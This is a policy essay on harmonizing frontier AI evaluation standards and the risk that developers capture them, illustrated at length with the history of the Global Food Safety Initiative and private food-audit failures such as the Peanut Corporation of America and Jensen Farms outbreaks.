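# Harmonized AI evaluation standards and developer control of what gets tested

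## What harmonizing evaluations means and how one group could come to control them

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or giving useful help with biological weapons. Governments and independent organisations test many of the same systems, often with their own methods. These tests, called evaluations, grew out of research but now appear in regulation too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that evaluations by outsiders are included in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and in an Illinois law, SB 315, which also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Developers, governments and standards bodies are trying to merge the many tests into common ones, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards body to do this. Whoever writes a common test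 gains some power over all the developers whose systems have to take it.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, describes one in which a model has to break into a simulated company network, Zero Energy, without human help. AISI gave the network stronger defences than an earlier one and did not deliberately plant a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result measures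 what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get the released product to do.

### The case for common evaluations

People want common evaluations first of all because they want to compare results. An evaluation applies one measure to many systems and so puts them on a single scale, as Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, explain. That works only while everybody uses the same measure, and at present they don't: *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outside assessments of leading models vary substantially in scope, access, rigour and transparency. An official who reads two such assessments cannot easily tell whether the models differ or only the tests. (A common scale can still measure the wrong thing. Abdu and Jacobs give the example of GPT-4's passing score on the bar exam, which is some way from being able to practise law.)

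Expertise is also scarce, and evaluators waste it when they repeat each other's work. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) worried in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* that half the field might study deception while nobody looked at long-range planning or concentration of power. They still wanted some repetition, since a young science needs people to check one another's results.

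They also worried that companies would shop for an easy test. If the law lets a company release a model once any accredited evaluator has passed it, evaluators with low standards will attract the most customers and strict ones will lose business. Countries can do something similar by adopting the least demanding standard they can find. The free-market think tank R Street expects competition between private schemes to have the opposite effect, because an evaluator whose assurances proved worthless would lose credibility and then money. Which effect wins out depends on whether buyers can tell a lax evaluator from a strict one before something goes wrong, and they may get little chance to learn this when the dangers are rare and severe.

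Harmonization means replacing or aligning several standards so that many parties accept one result. It can take three quite different forms.

- With a shared test, everyone runs the same tasks under the same rules and scores them in the same way.
- Under mutual acceptance, each country or evaluator keeps its own test but recognises the others' results. A developer that passed in London would not have to repeat the exercise in Washington.
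- In scheme benchmarking, a central body writes a list of requirements and checks whole certification programmes against it. (A certification programme is a standard together with the audits and certificates that show a firm meets it.) The Global Food Safety Initiative, which large retailers set up, works this way.

The three forms carry different risks. A flaw in a shared test affects every result. Under mutual acceptance, developers can again shop for a lenient evaluator if one partner is lax, because all the partners accept its certificate. Scheme benchmarking allows different methods, but only as far as the list permits.

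### What a single test gives up

A hypothetical example shows how much a variety of methods can help evaluators find hazards. Four evaluators examine a new model that contains a hazard. Each has a 50% chance of spotting it, and these chances are independent because the evaluators use different methods. The probability that all four miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%, so at least one spots it about 94% of the time.

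Now suppose all four adopt one shared test, which also has a 50% chance of revealing the hazard. Running it four times adds nothing, because everyone who uses it will miss the same hazards. The chance of detection drops to 50%. To match the four separate tests, the shared test would have to miss one such hazard in sixteen instead of one in two.

The 94% figure depends on two assumptions, both of which can fail. One is that the evaluators are independent. If the four succeed or fail together on half of all hazards, the figure falls to about 72%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had reason to doubt the independence of the evaluators they surveyed in 2023. Of the six organisations on their list, they credited only the RAND Corporation with a strong record of objective research, and they saw close ties between the others and the developers.

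The other assumption is that somebody acts on every finding. Let the developer try the four evaluators in turn and keep the first pass it gets. The hazard now blocks release only if all four spot it, which happens about 6% of the time. So the same four evaluators give 94% protection when any one of them can raise the alarm and 6% when any one of them can wave the model through. The mediocre shared test, at 50%, is much worse than the first arrangement and much better than the second. (Letting any evaluator raise the alarm has a price too. If each wrongly flags a safe model 10% of the time, four independent evaluators will wrongly flag it about 34% of the time.)

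### Six points of control

Someone has to settle six questions in any shared evaluation: which dangers it covers, where the pass mark lies, how the test works, who may test, what access testers get, and who decides on revisions. These decisions largely fix the standard's stringency, meaning how demanding its scope, pass mark, test method and checking are. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, has a similar list of what an AI standard should contain, including performance requirements, validation methods and an acceptable level of risk. None of the six decisions is purely technical. For example, Yoo wants acceptable risk measured against real-world alternatives instead of against zero, and someone who disagrees will want a different pass mark.

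Scope comes first because a test cannot reveal a danger it does not cover. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspected that evaluators with strong ties to developers might give less attention to certain risks, such as the concentration of economic and political power. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a different gap, in which assessors focus on what models can do and give comparatively little attention to how well the companies govern themselves.

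The choice of pass mark can change which models count as dangerous. AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, an earlier simulated network attack with 32 steps, in 6 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Both models would count as dangerous under a rule that requires only one success, but only the Anthropic model would if the rule required success in most attempts.

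The test method gives a group subtler ways to influence results. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* varied how many tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, each model could use in an attack. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A committee could make models look much less capable by writing a low token limit into the protocol, and I doubt many outsiders would notice.

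Control over evaluations depends on both who does the testing and what access they get. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that evaluators with personal connections to the leading developers had the advantage in 2023. An accreditation rule could widen that group or make it permanent. Accredited testers would still depend on what the developer shows them, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that companies also frequently update their systems without letting outsiders repeat the assessment. This matters because a later version of the same model can be markedly more capable. For example, the newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated attacks that AISI was then using.

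Revision matters more in AI than in most industries because the tests become outdated so quickly. No model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026, and by December two models had solved the much harder Zero Energy. A group that could delay a revision for a year could keep a test in force after it had stopped distinguishing between leading models. Mueller and Yoo (2025) point out in *Taking Standards Seriously* that standards bodies have different rules on participation, agenda-setting and voting, and that these rules can significantly influence a standard's content.

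A company can also gain control without sitting on any committee. Mueller and Yoo mention CUDA, chipmaker NVIDIA's computing platform, which became an industry standard through wide use rather than a vote. Abdu and Jacobs see a related risk in AI evaluations, because the companies that sell AI also design and promote many of the tests, and policymakers then treat those tests as if they were formal standards backed by expert consensus.

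### What counts as capture

Capture occurs when a regulated or dominant group causes a lasting shift in a rule or test away from its public purpose and towards the group's own interests. This extends the definition that Carpenter and Moss (2014) proposed for government regulation in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* to private standards, which a dominant group may also capture.

Capture can make rules either stricter or weaker. Older theories focused on established firms that seek burdensome rules to keep newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms make a rule weaker or cheaper to obey. In AI testing, corrosive capture might remove a danger from the scope or lower the pass mark, which would suit developers of every size. Capture that keeps newcomers out might instead require an expensive procedure that only the largest developers already have in place, so even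 a strict standard may have been captured.

Capture also comes in degrees. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if a rule's benefits, minus its costs and the loss from capture, still make the rule worth having, and strong if they don't. A common evaluation that large developers have skewed somewhat in their favour could still be better than none, and the sensible response would then be to repair it.

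A convincing claim of capture needs four pieces of evidence:

- a changed text, such as a deleted requirement or a looser threshold, or a change in how testers apply the text;
- a beneficiary, meaning a group that gains from the change;
- traceable influence, such as drafts, votes, payments or correspondence that connect the group's deliberate efforts to the change;
- a worse public outcome than the likely alternative, for example more hazards that go undetected.

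Carpenter and Moss ask for much the same, and they insist that anyone alleging capture define the public interest in terms that evidence could contradict. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking to statutes for that definition. A private AI standard often has no statute behind it, so an investigator would have to use the standards body's stated purpose, an earlier draft or a competing standard. There is also no agreed unit for measuring the size of the shift. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* asks whether one slightly weakened rule is enough. Under the definition used here, it is enough only if the change lasts.

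Showing that a group had the motive and opportunity to capture a regulator does not show that it did so. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new federal railroad commission, because the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have since quoted the letter as a sign of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it is a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter and contains no evidence of what the commission later did. Showing that a group benefited from a decision is not enough either. In 1927 US regulators declined to open more of the spectrum to radio broadcasters, which protected the existing stations, and later writers suspected those stations of quiet influence. David Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the record and found essentially no evidence of it, and listeners and radio manufacturers had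 also supported the decision.

The same caution applies when AI developers help to write a test. They know their models better than anyone else, and a committee without them might write a test that does not work. Carpenter and Moss cite Nolan McCarty's analysis that in complex industries, regulators who sincerely pursue the public interest may still seem to favour firms because they need the firms' information. Carpenter and Moss concede that their definition, which requires proof of intent, may miss real cases of capture. The hardest kind of capture to prove is what James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which officials come to share an industry's view of the world and no longer need persuading.

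### Who gains when audits merge

A second invented example shows why a gain for large developers should be interpreted carefully. A large developer has annual revenue of $2 billion, and a small one has $20 million. Three customers each require a separate safety audit, and each audit costs $1 million whatever the developer's size. The customers then agree to accept one broader audit that costs $1.5 million.

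| Developer | Cost before (share of revenue) | Cost after (share of revenue) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large, sells to all three customers | $3 million (0.15%) | $1.5 million (0.075%) |
| Small, sells to all three customers | $3 million (15%) | $1.5 million (7.5%) |
| Small, sells to one customer | $1 million (5%) | $1.5 million (7.5%) |

If the small developer sells to all three customers, the merger saves it 7.5% of its revenue, a far larger share than the large developer saves. If it sells to only one, its audit costs rise by half while the large developer's fall by half. The merged audit is the same in both cases, but it saves a developer money only if it costs less than the audits the developer previously had to buy.

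R Street argues that burdensome AI rules tend to fall hardest on small firms and newcomers, and that established firms may support such rules for that reason. The last row of the table fits that pattern, although nobody in the example tried to harm the small developer. Moss and Carpenter likewise cite research showing that large firms can gain an advantage from regulation without capture. To tell whether capture occurred, an investigator would have to find out how the broader audit's requirements were chosen. Suppose the large developer had pressed for a costly procedure it already followed, and the customers had dropped a cheaper draft that would have found just as many hazards. The table would look the same, but there would be a case for calling it capture.

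## How large retailers built a common benchmark for food safety schemes

European supermarkets had a problem with duplicate audits in the 1990s. In 2000 a group of them founded the Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI) to benchmark the rival certification programmes against a common list of requirements. A factory with a certificate from any recognised programme should then be able to sell to every participating buyer. Large food companies have controlled the list ever since, at first only supermarkets and later also manufacturers and restaurant chains.

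### Why supermarkets began to inspect their suppliers

According to *Private food safety standards, private law, and the EU* (Verbruggen, 2020), scholars usually trace private food standards to Britain's Food Safety Act of 1990. The Act made firms criminally liable for selling unsafe food, even without proof of fault. A firm could escape liability by showing that it had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence, so a supermarket that sold another company's pies under its own label now needed evidence that it had checked that company.

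Food scares, especially the BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis of the 1990s, pushed retailers elsewhere in Europe in the same direction. In 1999 the European Union extended strict liability for defective products to unprocessed farm produce. Under those rules, a retailer that puts its own brand on a lettuce is as liable as the grower.

British retailers at first accepted their suppliers' own assurances. They hired inspectors after the 1990 Act, according to Henson's *Lessons from Private Food Safety Standards as a Governance Mechanism*, a background paper for the World Bank's 2025 World Development Report. This was expensive, and it made changing suppliers slow because the retailer had to inspect each new one first. The retailers did not see food safety as something to compete on, so they began to write shared standards and have independent auditors check suppliers against them. EurepGAP, a standard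 for farms that is now called GlobalGAP, dates from 1997, and the British Retail Consortium's standard for food factories from 1998.

The shared standards saved retailers money, but they multiplied. A supplier to several chains often needed several certificates, and the requirements sometimes conflicted. Thirteen chains based in Europe, including Tesco, Carrefour, Ahold and Walmart's British subsidiary Asda, set up GFSI to deal with this. According to Havinga and Verbruggen (2023), in *The Evolution of the Global Food Safety Initiative*, the founders wanted one global standard, or at most a few, that they could ask all suppliers to meet. They chose to let the rival programmes continue and benchmark them against a common document, first published in 2001, rather than write a standard themselves.

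### How a programme gains recognition

GFSI is at the top of several layers of checking. Auditors from a certification body inspect the factory or farm, and an accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent. A programme owner writes the standard that the auditors apply, and GFSI checks the programme. GFSI's (2022) governance rules forbid it to own a programme, issue certificates or accredit anyone.

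The process runs as follows:

1. GFSI publishes its benchmarking requirements, the minimum conditions for a programme.
2. A programme owner applies. It must already have contracts with at least two accredited certification bodies.
3. An assessor whom GFSI calls a benchmark leader compares the programme's documents with the requirements and then visits the owner's office.
4. The owner draws up a plan to correct any gaps, members of the public can comment, and the owner completes the corrections.
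5. GFSI's Steering Committee grants or refuses recognition, after hearing the recommendation of the benchmark leader and GFSI's senior technical manager.
6. GFSI keeps checking that the programme still matches the requirements, and the committee can suspend or withdraw recognition.

The committee has used these powers. In August 2024 GFSI announced that it had voted to recognise version 6 of FSSC 22000, one of the large factory standards. Two months earlier, it had reported that the Equitable Food Initiative's programmes were suspended until their owner could show that they met the requirements again.

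Every edition of the requirements has had the same core. A certified business must have a food safety management system, follow good practice for its trade, and apply HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), a method for identifying its own hazards and controlling the points where they arise. The 2020 edition added specific requirements for twenty kinds of activity, from farming to packaging. Animal welfare, the environment and working conditions are outside GFSI's remit.

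The requirements also regulate programme owners. For example, owners must publish a register of valid certificates and, since the 2020 edition, review each certification body's performance every year. EFSIS, a British auditing company's standard, was one of the first four that GFSI recognised. Havinga and Verbruggen report that its owner did not reapply for recognition because it could not meet two newer conditions: a programme had to be open to firms other than the owner's members or customers, and the owner was not allowed to carry out the audits itself. The benchmark therefore removed a conflict of interest that a supplier choosing a certificate might never have noticed.

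### How buyers make a voluntary certificate compulsory

A chain of private contracts, which Verbruggen sets out, obliges suppliers to hold a GFSI-recognised certificate, though no law requires one. The programme owner licenses a certification body to award its certificate. The supplier hires and pays that body, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the supplier happy. The supermarket's purchasing contract requires certification and may also require the supplier to buy only from certified businesses, which extends the obligation to firms the supermarket has never dealt with. A supplier that loses its certificate can lose the contract without anyone going to court.

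The pressure on suppliers depends on the size of the buyers. A jam maker can ignore one small shop that wants a certificate, but it has little choice if the few chains that sell most of the country's groceries all want one. GFSI broke through in the United States in 2007, after Walmart made certification mandatory for its suppliers. Henson concludes that, in practice, such standards have become compulsory in many food markets.

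By 2021 twelve recognised programmes had issued over 150,000 certificates in 162 countries, according to Havinga and Verbruggen. GFSI (2021) reported 871,491 certificates, but this was a running total since 2014 and presumably includes many renewals. The number of programmes has since changed slightly. For example, GFSI announced in June 2025 that the Japan GAP Foundation was ending its ASIAGAP scheme and withdrawing. GFSI's current list has 20 recognised standards, eight of which come from two owners, BRCGS (the British Retail Consortium's former standards business) and IFS. Henson estimates that five or six standards cover most of the world's certified food factories, which number more than 100,000.

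Henson also points out that this is regulation of sellers by their customers rather than self-regulation. A supermarket that helps weaken the benchmark will sell the resulting food under its own name and may be liable for it. AI developers, by contrast, are in the suppliers' position, because a common evaluation tests their own products. A closer parallel to the early GFSI would be a group of banks and hospitals that wrote joint safety requirements for the AI models they buy.

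### Who has held the votes

Retailers once controlled GFSI alone but now share control with manufacturers. The table's figures up to 2021 come from Havinga and Verbruggen. The last row is a count of the members GFSI now lists, with the fruit company Dole treated as a manufacturer.

| Date | Body | Members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | Taskforce | 13 European supermarket chains |
| 2004 | Board | 8 retailers |
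| 2008 | Board | Retailers, newly joined by manufacturers and food service companies |
| 2020 | Board | 11 retailers, 10 manufacturers, 2 food service companies |
| 2021 | Steering Committee | 13 manufacturers, 9 retailers and food service companies |
| After November 2025 | Steering Committee | 9 manufacturers, 6 retailers, 3 restaurant chains |

Manufacturers therefore had a majority in 2021 but now hold half the seats. An earlier GFSI list shows the Starbucks representative as retail vice co-chair, so restaurant chains apparently count as retail, which gives each side nine seats.

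Neither manufacturers nor retailers can pass a proposal alone. Under the 2022 GFSI rules, the committee first seeks consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs the votes of more than two thirds of those attending, with a reasonable balance of manufacturers and retailers among the supporters. With all 18 members present, that takes 13 votes, so any six companies can block a change. When a vote fails, the co-chairs and staff can take the proposal to the chief executives of the member companies.

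The committee also chooses its own successors. Candidates must come from a retailer or manufacturer that belongs to the Consumer Goods Forum, GFSI's parent industry association, and whose chief executive has nominated them. Sitting members then vote on the application. The Forum has about 400 members, and its board of more than 50 chief executives approves GFSI's strategy. Until 2020 the Forum also appointed GFSI's chair, and it still employs the staff. The selection criteria call for significant representation of small companies as well as large ones, but the committee's current members include Walmart, Nestlé, PepsiCo and Coca-Cola. In 2023 Havinga and Verbruggen found no small firms or farmers on the board.

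The rules bar trade associations, programme owners, certification bodies, accreditation bodies and other service providers from the committee to protect its impartiality. A programme owner with a seat could vote on its own recognition and on that of its rivals. Manufacturers also have a conflict of interest. They buy ingredients, but they also sell to supermarkets, and since 2008 they have helped set requirements that auditors apply to factories like theirs. This makes GFSI more like an AI standards body run by developers today than it was in its first years.

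Consumers and governments have no vote either, and campaigning organisations (NGOs) take no part in GFSI. The absence of NGOs may be partly because GFSI's remit excludes the labour and environmental issues that many of them work on.

In 2023 Havinga and Verbruggen observed that no recognised programme covered food retailing itself, even though retailers had started GFSI and remained powerful in it. This gap in the remit suited the founders. The one exception on the current list is Freshcare's supply chain standard for fresh produce, which includes retail and wholesale in its scope.

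None of this is enough to show capture as the previous section defined it. Retailers set up GFSI themselves, partly to cut their own costs, so they did not take over a public standard and change it to suit themselves. But GFSI also promises safe food for everyone, and anyone claiming capture would have to identify a requirement that the large companies had shifted away from that promise.

### Which safeguards moved power and which gave advice

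GFSI has adopted safeguards against domination by its founders, many in response to criticism. Almost all of them give outsiders a way to express their views without changing who can vote.

GFSI has consulted outsiders since the beginning. It circulated a draft of its first requirements in 2001 and included outside comments in the second edition a year later. The latest consultation, on the 2024 requirements, ran from July to September 2024 and drew more than 2,500 comments, according to GFSI. In its response, GFSI (2024) said it had also accepted comments that arrived after the deadline. It published the comments and its answers in *Full Consultation Feedback anonymised* (2024). One respondent reported a debate about recognising programmes with only one certification body, and warned that this risked creating a monopoly. GFSI agreed to keep the minimum at two.

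Publishing the answers makes it harder for GFSI to quietly ignore a good objection. But GFSI removed the respondents' names, so an outsider who suspects that a large company got a requirement softened cannot use the document to trace the request.

Outsiders have more influence over drafting. GFSI announced a stakeholder group in 2002, and in 2006 it replaced a retailers-only taskforce with a technical committee that also included certifiers and programme owners. In March 2008 that committee had members from 50 organisations, including 14 retailers, 10 manufacturers and 12 certification bodies. It wrote the requirements and the board approved them. The working group that drafted the 2024 edition had a similar mix. Drafters can shape much of a long technical text, because senior executives are unlikely to rewrite every clause. But the Steering Committee and its technical subcommittee choose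 the priorities for each revision, and the Steering Committee can change who drafts it. The 2015 and 2019 rules reserved four working-group seats each for manufacturers, retailers, certification or accreditation bodies, and service providers, plus places for all recognised programme owners. The 2021 rules dropped those numbers and asked only for balance "where possible".

GFSI also has scientific advisers from outside the industry. Its Science and Technology Advisory Group has five to fifteen members, typically from universities, research institutes or government bodies. They report on new hazards and can record disagreements among themselves. They cannot add a requirement, and GFSI's staff and technical committee must agree before they start a research study.

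GFSI has become more transparent, with some gaps. Anyone can now read its requirements and an 87-page rulebook, and can see which stage each applicant has reached. In 2005, by contrast, an official at GFSI's parent body declined to name three standards under review because rejection might embarrass their owners. Havinga and Verbruggen found GFSI less open about its finances, and could not find the register of benchmarking committee members that the 2015 and 2019 rules had promised. Publishing the rulebook helps critics see who makes the decisions, but doesn't give them a role in making them.

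Governments have met regularly with GFSI since 2016. In 2020 a committee took over the planning of these meetings, with eleven seats for national government bodies, six for international public organisations and one for GFSI's board. Public officials have no seats on the committee that sets GFSI's requirements. Through GFSI, industry also judges some government standards. Since 2014 public authorities have been able to ask GFSI to declare their voluntary standards technically equivalent to its benchmark, and agencies in China, Canada and the United States have done so.

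Governments have more power outside GFSI because they can decide how much its certificates are worth to a business. In a 2015 survey that Verbruggen cites, ten European food authorities said they took membership of private schemes into account when planning inspections. Some authorities have set their own quality criteria for the schemes they will accept. A regulator that finds a scheme too lax can go back to inspecting its members as often as other businesses.

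Programme owners have a different source of influence, since GFSI owns no programmes and has nothing to recognise if they stop applying. This seems to have mattered in 2025. The new requirements came with an implementation guide, GFSI's *Benchmarking Requirements v2024 Process Handbook Part I* (2024). The guide's interpretation of the requirements caused disputes, and applications were late. After several meetings with programme owners, GFSI put the handbook on hold for review and gave recognised programmes six more months to apply, until 17 May 2026.

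GFSI also tried to settle a complaint about auditor qualifications. The new requirements call for a degree or a relevant higher education course "or equivalent", and experienced auditors without degrees feared exclusion. In an advisory note, reproduced in Tony's forum post *GFSI Unlocks Benchmarking for BMRs v2024 with New Governance Framework*, GFSI explained that it did not intend to exclude them. GFSI did not change the requirement, however, and it describes such notes as informative only. So the owners won more time and a review of the handbook, but the Steering Committee still made every decision.

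### Objections at the WTO, Codex and the WHO

The arrangement worried international bodies because governments already agreed food standards through the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) run jointly. An exporter in a poor country might meet Codex standards and its own country's laws, then find that European supermarkets also required a private certificate. Havinga and Verbruggen report that officials at the FAO and the World Trade Organization (WTO) saw private food safety standards mainly as a trade barrier for emerging markets.

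Verbruggen sets out three main complaints, drawing partly on a 2007 WTO paper and a 2010 Codex report. The first is that a few large retailers and processors write the standards, and producers, certifiers and NGOs have little say. The second is that these companies make their suppliers pay for certification, which is hardest for small firms and producers in developing countries. The third is that neither scientific evidence nor cost-benefit analysis had shown that the standards made food safer. (The next section looks at what happened at certified plants and on small farms.) Verbruggen concludes that trade law has not dealt effectively with the barriers these standards create. WTO agreements bind governments, not supermarkets making private purchasing contracts.

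The WHO renewed the criticism in June 2021, in a draft of its global food safety strategy. It warned that private standards might conflict with national controls, marginalise the authorities in exporting countries, and create difficulties for less developed countries that already met Codex standards. In a reply that November, GFSI called these assumptions outdated and incorrect. It argued that its requirements build on Codex and that recognised programmes require a business to obey local law before anything else. It also said that certification reduces duplicate audits and gives regulators useful information about where to send their inspectors.

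The reply is reasonably convincing about conflicts of law, since a programme that requires compliance with national rules is unlikely to contradict them often. It is less convincing about cost, because an exporter that already satisfies its own government and Codex still has to pay for an audit when its customers insist on one. GFSI's answer was the Global Markets Programme, launched in 2011 to take less developed businesses towards certification in stages. The programme makes certification easier to reach but gives those businesses no say in what certification requires. In late 2025 the Steering Committee paused work on a newer capability-building framework to free resources for its core activities.

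In the same reply, GFSI also objected that the WHO's advisory group on food safety had no members from the private sector and that the WHO had not explained how it chose the group's members. Critics of GFSI had been making similar complaints about its board for years.

GFSI and Codex influence each other. GFSI cites Codex as a foundation of its benchmark and attends Codex meetings as an observer. Under its rules, a working group of up to eleven company representatives prepares the positions GFSI takes there, with priority for Steering Committee and Forum members. GFSI publishes these positions, but large food companies can still use its observer status to argue for changes to the international standards on which their private benchmark relies.

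### Why retailers kept their own requirements

Harmonization did not stop individual retailers from adding their own requirements. Baines and Soon (2013), in *Private food safety and quality standards*, found that retailers continued to support their own standards despite GFSI, and doubted that they would give up the control over suppliers that these standards provided. The Dutch chain Ahold, for example, was one of GFSI's founders, yet in 2012 it required suppliers of fresh produce to keep pesticide residues within half the EU's legal limits.

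This seems to conflict with GFSI's own rules, under which companies on the Steering Committee are expected to accept every recognised programme in their supply chains. In practice, a retailer can accept the certificate and still add conditions to its contract. The common benchmark therefore sets a minimum for suppliers but doesn't limit what a powerful buyer can ask. This helps safety, because a retailer that spots a hazard the benchmark has missed can act without waiting for 12 other companies to agree. The same freedom would be valuable in AI, where a government or a large customer might want to run tests that a common evaluation leaves out.

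Henson reports that some large retailers and restaurant chains now doubt whether the recognised standards are equivalent, particularly in the quality of their auditing. GFSI added to these doubts when it declared some government-owned standards equivalent, most notably China's. These buyers have begun to insist on one particular standard or to add their own requirements, so some suppliers may again have to pay for more than one certificate.

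## What common food standards did to strictness, small suppliers and new methods

GFSI has tightened its benchmark with each edition since 2001. Over the same period, private auditors gave top ratings to several American food businesses shortly before their products made people ill. The available studies cannot show whether harmonization itself made food safer, because none compares a single common benchmark with a set of rival standards. They compare certified firms with uncertified ones, or follow one trade over several years.

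### Requirements that grew with each edition

Beyond its core requirements, the early GFSI benchmark had little more than a list of what an application should contain, the steps of the procedure and some time limits, according to *The Evolution of the Global Food Safety Initiative*. GFSI usually added to it after a weakness attracted attention, by setting up a working group whose proposals often went into the next edition. Rules on food fraud followed the European horsemeat scandal, for example, and since 2019 auditors have had to pass a knowledge exam. The eighth edition, in 2020, added elements of food safety culture and two categories for hygienic design, according to Packaging World's *GFSI Releases New Benchmarking Requirements*.

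The latest edition continues in this direction. According to GFSI's (2024) summary of the changes, certified sites must now assess their own food safety culture, verify that their cleaning works, and have a written procedure for managing changes that could affect safety. Certification bodies must carry out extra audits if they have reason to suspect that a certificate is unsound.

GFSI also dropped some conditions, mainly for the owners of certification programmes. A new programme no longer needs ten valid certificates in each category or a year of operation before it applies, and a government may now own it. These changes make it easier for new programmes to enter but don't relax the requirements for factories.

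One clause still limits what outsiders can learn by giving the audited business ownership of the audit report and control over who may see it. The US Department of Agriculture took the opposite approach in 2008, when it began to publish which chicken plants did best and worst in its *Salmonella* tests. *Signaling Food Safety* (Lim, Zheng and Ollinger, 2026) notes that overall *Salmonella* rates then fell sharply, although the worst plants barely improved.

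### Outbreaks at plants with superior ratings

An audit can miss a hazard because the standard does not penalise it, or because the auditor overlooks something the standard does cover. GFSI can rewrite a weak standard, but weak checking is harder to fix because the auditor has to find things that the plant may prefer to hide.

The Peanut Corporation of America is mainly a case of weak checking. Its products were linked to nearly 700 illnesses and at least nine deaths in an outbreak that came to light in late 2008. In March 2008, the auditing firm AIB International had given the company's plant in Blakely, Georgia, 910 points out of 1,000, a "superior" rating. A second firm, NSF Cook & Thurber, gave it 91 out of 100 in April, which counted as "excellent", according to Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009). But an NSF executive told Supermarket News,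 a trade paper, that this score put the plant in the bottom quarter of the firm's audits that year, which customers who saw only the word "excellent" would not have guessed.

The plant's own laboratory tests had already found *Salmonella*. AIB's chief executive said that seven tests came back positive in early 2008, and that the company shipped the product after a negative retest. AIB's auditor checked that the plant had a testing programme but did not ask for the results. NSF's auditor did ask, and the company withheld those that were positive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) obtained the positive results in January 2009 only by invoking a bioterrorism law.

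The auditors also announced their visits in advance. A former manager said that the plant got a thorough cleaning only before AIB's annual inspection and was a mess again within weeks. Georgia's agriculture department did little better. It visited in June and October 2008 and reported no serious problems that the plant had not corrected. By contrast, Nestlé inspected the company's plants in 2002 and 2006 and both times declined to buy from them, according to barfblog's *Why would anyone brag about AIB?*.

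None of these failures happened under a GFSI-recognised programme. GFSI recognised four standards at the time: SQF (Safe Quality Food, an American standard), the British Retail Consortium's standard (BRC), the International Food Standard and Dutch HACCP. AIB was accredited to audit against BRC, but it inspected the peanut plant under a different programme. An SQF executive argued that her organisation's auditors would have demanded proof of the test results. That would have corrected AIB's mistake, but NSF's experience suggests that a dishonest company could still have shown only the good results. SQF auditors also announced their visits, took payment from the plants they audited and did not have to collect their own samples.

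The same risk exists in AI. An auditor who confirms that a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities but never reads the results would repeat AIB's mistake. An auditor who reads only the results the developer chooses to share would be in NSF's position.

Jensen Farms, a family business in Colorado, shows more clearly what a weak standard can do. In 2011 its cantaloupes caused an outbreak of listeriosis, a bacterial infection. *Science Sidelined* (Bailin, 2013) reports 147 people ill and 33 dead. An auditor who visited the packing shed on 25 July, shortly before the outbreak, gave it 96%, again a "superior" rating. The main account of the audit is the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012).

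The auditor, who worked for a subcontractor of the auditing company Primus Labs, spent about four hours there. He wrote on the front page that the farm washed its melons without any antimicrobial solution such as chlorine, which the FDA later called a probable cause of the contamination. He deducted no points for it because Primus marked farms down for breaking FDA regulations but not for ignoring FDA guidance, and there was only guidance for cantaloupe processing.

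The president of Primus told the committee's staff that his company would be "a rogue element" if it held the industry to higher standards than the current baseline. Being stricter is difficult for an auditor that competes for customers, and a common standard could help by raising the baseline for everyone at once. It could also do harm if auditors come to see whatever it leaves out as outside their responsibility.

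Checking may have been weak at Jensen Farms too. *Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak*, by Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, compares the July audit with what the FDA found in September. The FDA reported that the design of the packing shed let water pool on the floor, while the audit had given full marks for floors with no standing water. The inspections were two months apart, but the design flaw had probably been there in July as well.

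After the 2010 audit, the farm's owners asked the auditor how they could improve. According to them, he suggested replacing their melon cooler, which recirculated its water, though he told the committee's staff that he did not remember whether he had given any advice. The owners bought equipment that had previously processed potatoes, and the FDA named this equipment as another probable cause of the contamination. GFSI's rules against combining auditing with consulting address this kind of conflict. The committee's report does not link the audit to any GFSI-recognised programme, so Jensen Farms is not evidence that the benchmark failed either.

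*The role of third-party certification in food safety outcomes* (Wang, 2021) describes a case that may be closer to GFSI. In 2019, investigators traced some of the ground beef in a *Salmonella* outbreak to a Californian meat company that had held audit grades of A or AA since 2013. Thirteen people fell ill and one died. Wang does not name the audit programme, but BRC, which GFSI recognises, uses grades of this kind.

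Wang also summarises research on audits against the BRC standard. One study found that plants received higher grades where more certification bodies competed for their business. Another found that American firms tended to choose certification bodies that were nearby, familiar or considered lenient. GFSI recognition therefore does not remove the incentive to shop for an easy auditor. Lytton and McAllister (2014), in *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing*, regard the conflict of interest as built into any system in which the audited firm pays. (A later section covers an experiment that assigned auditors at random.)

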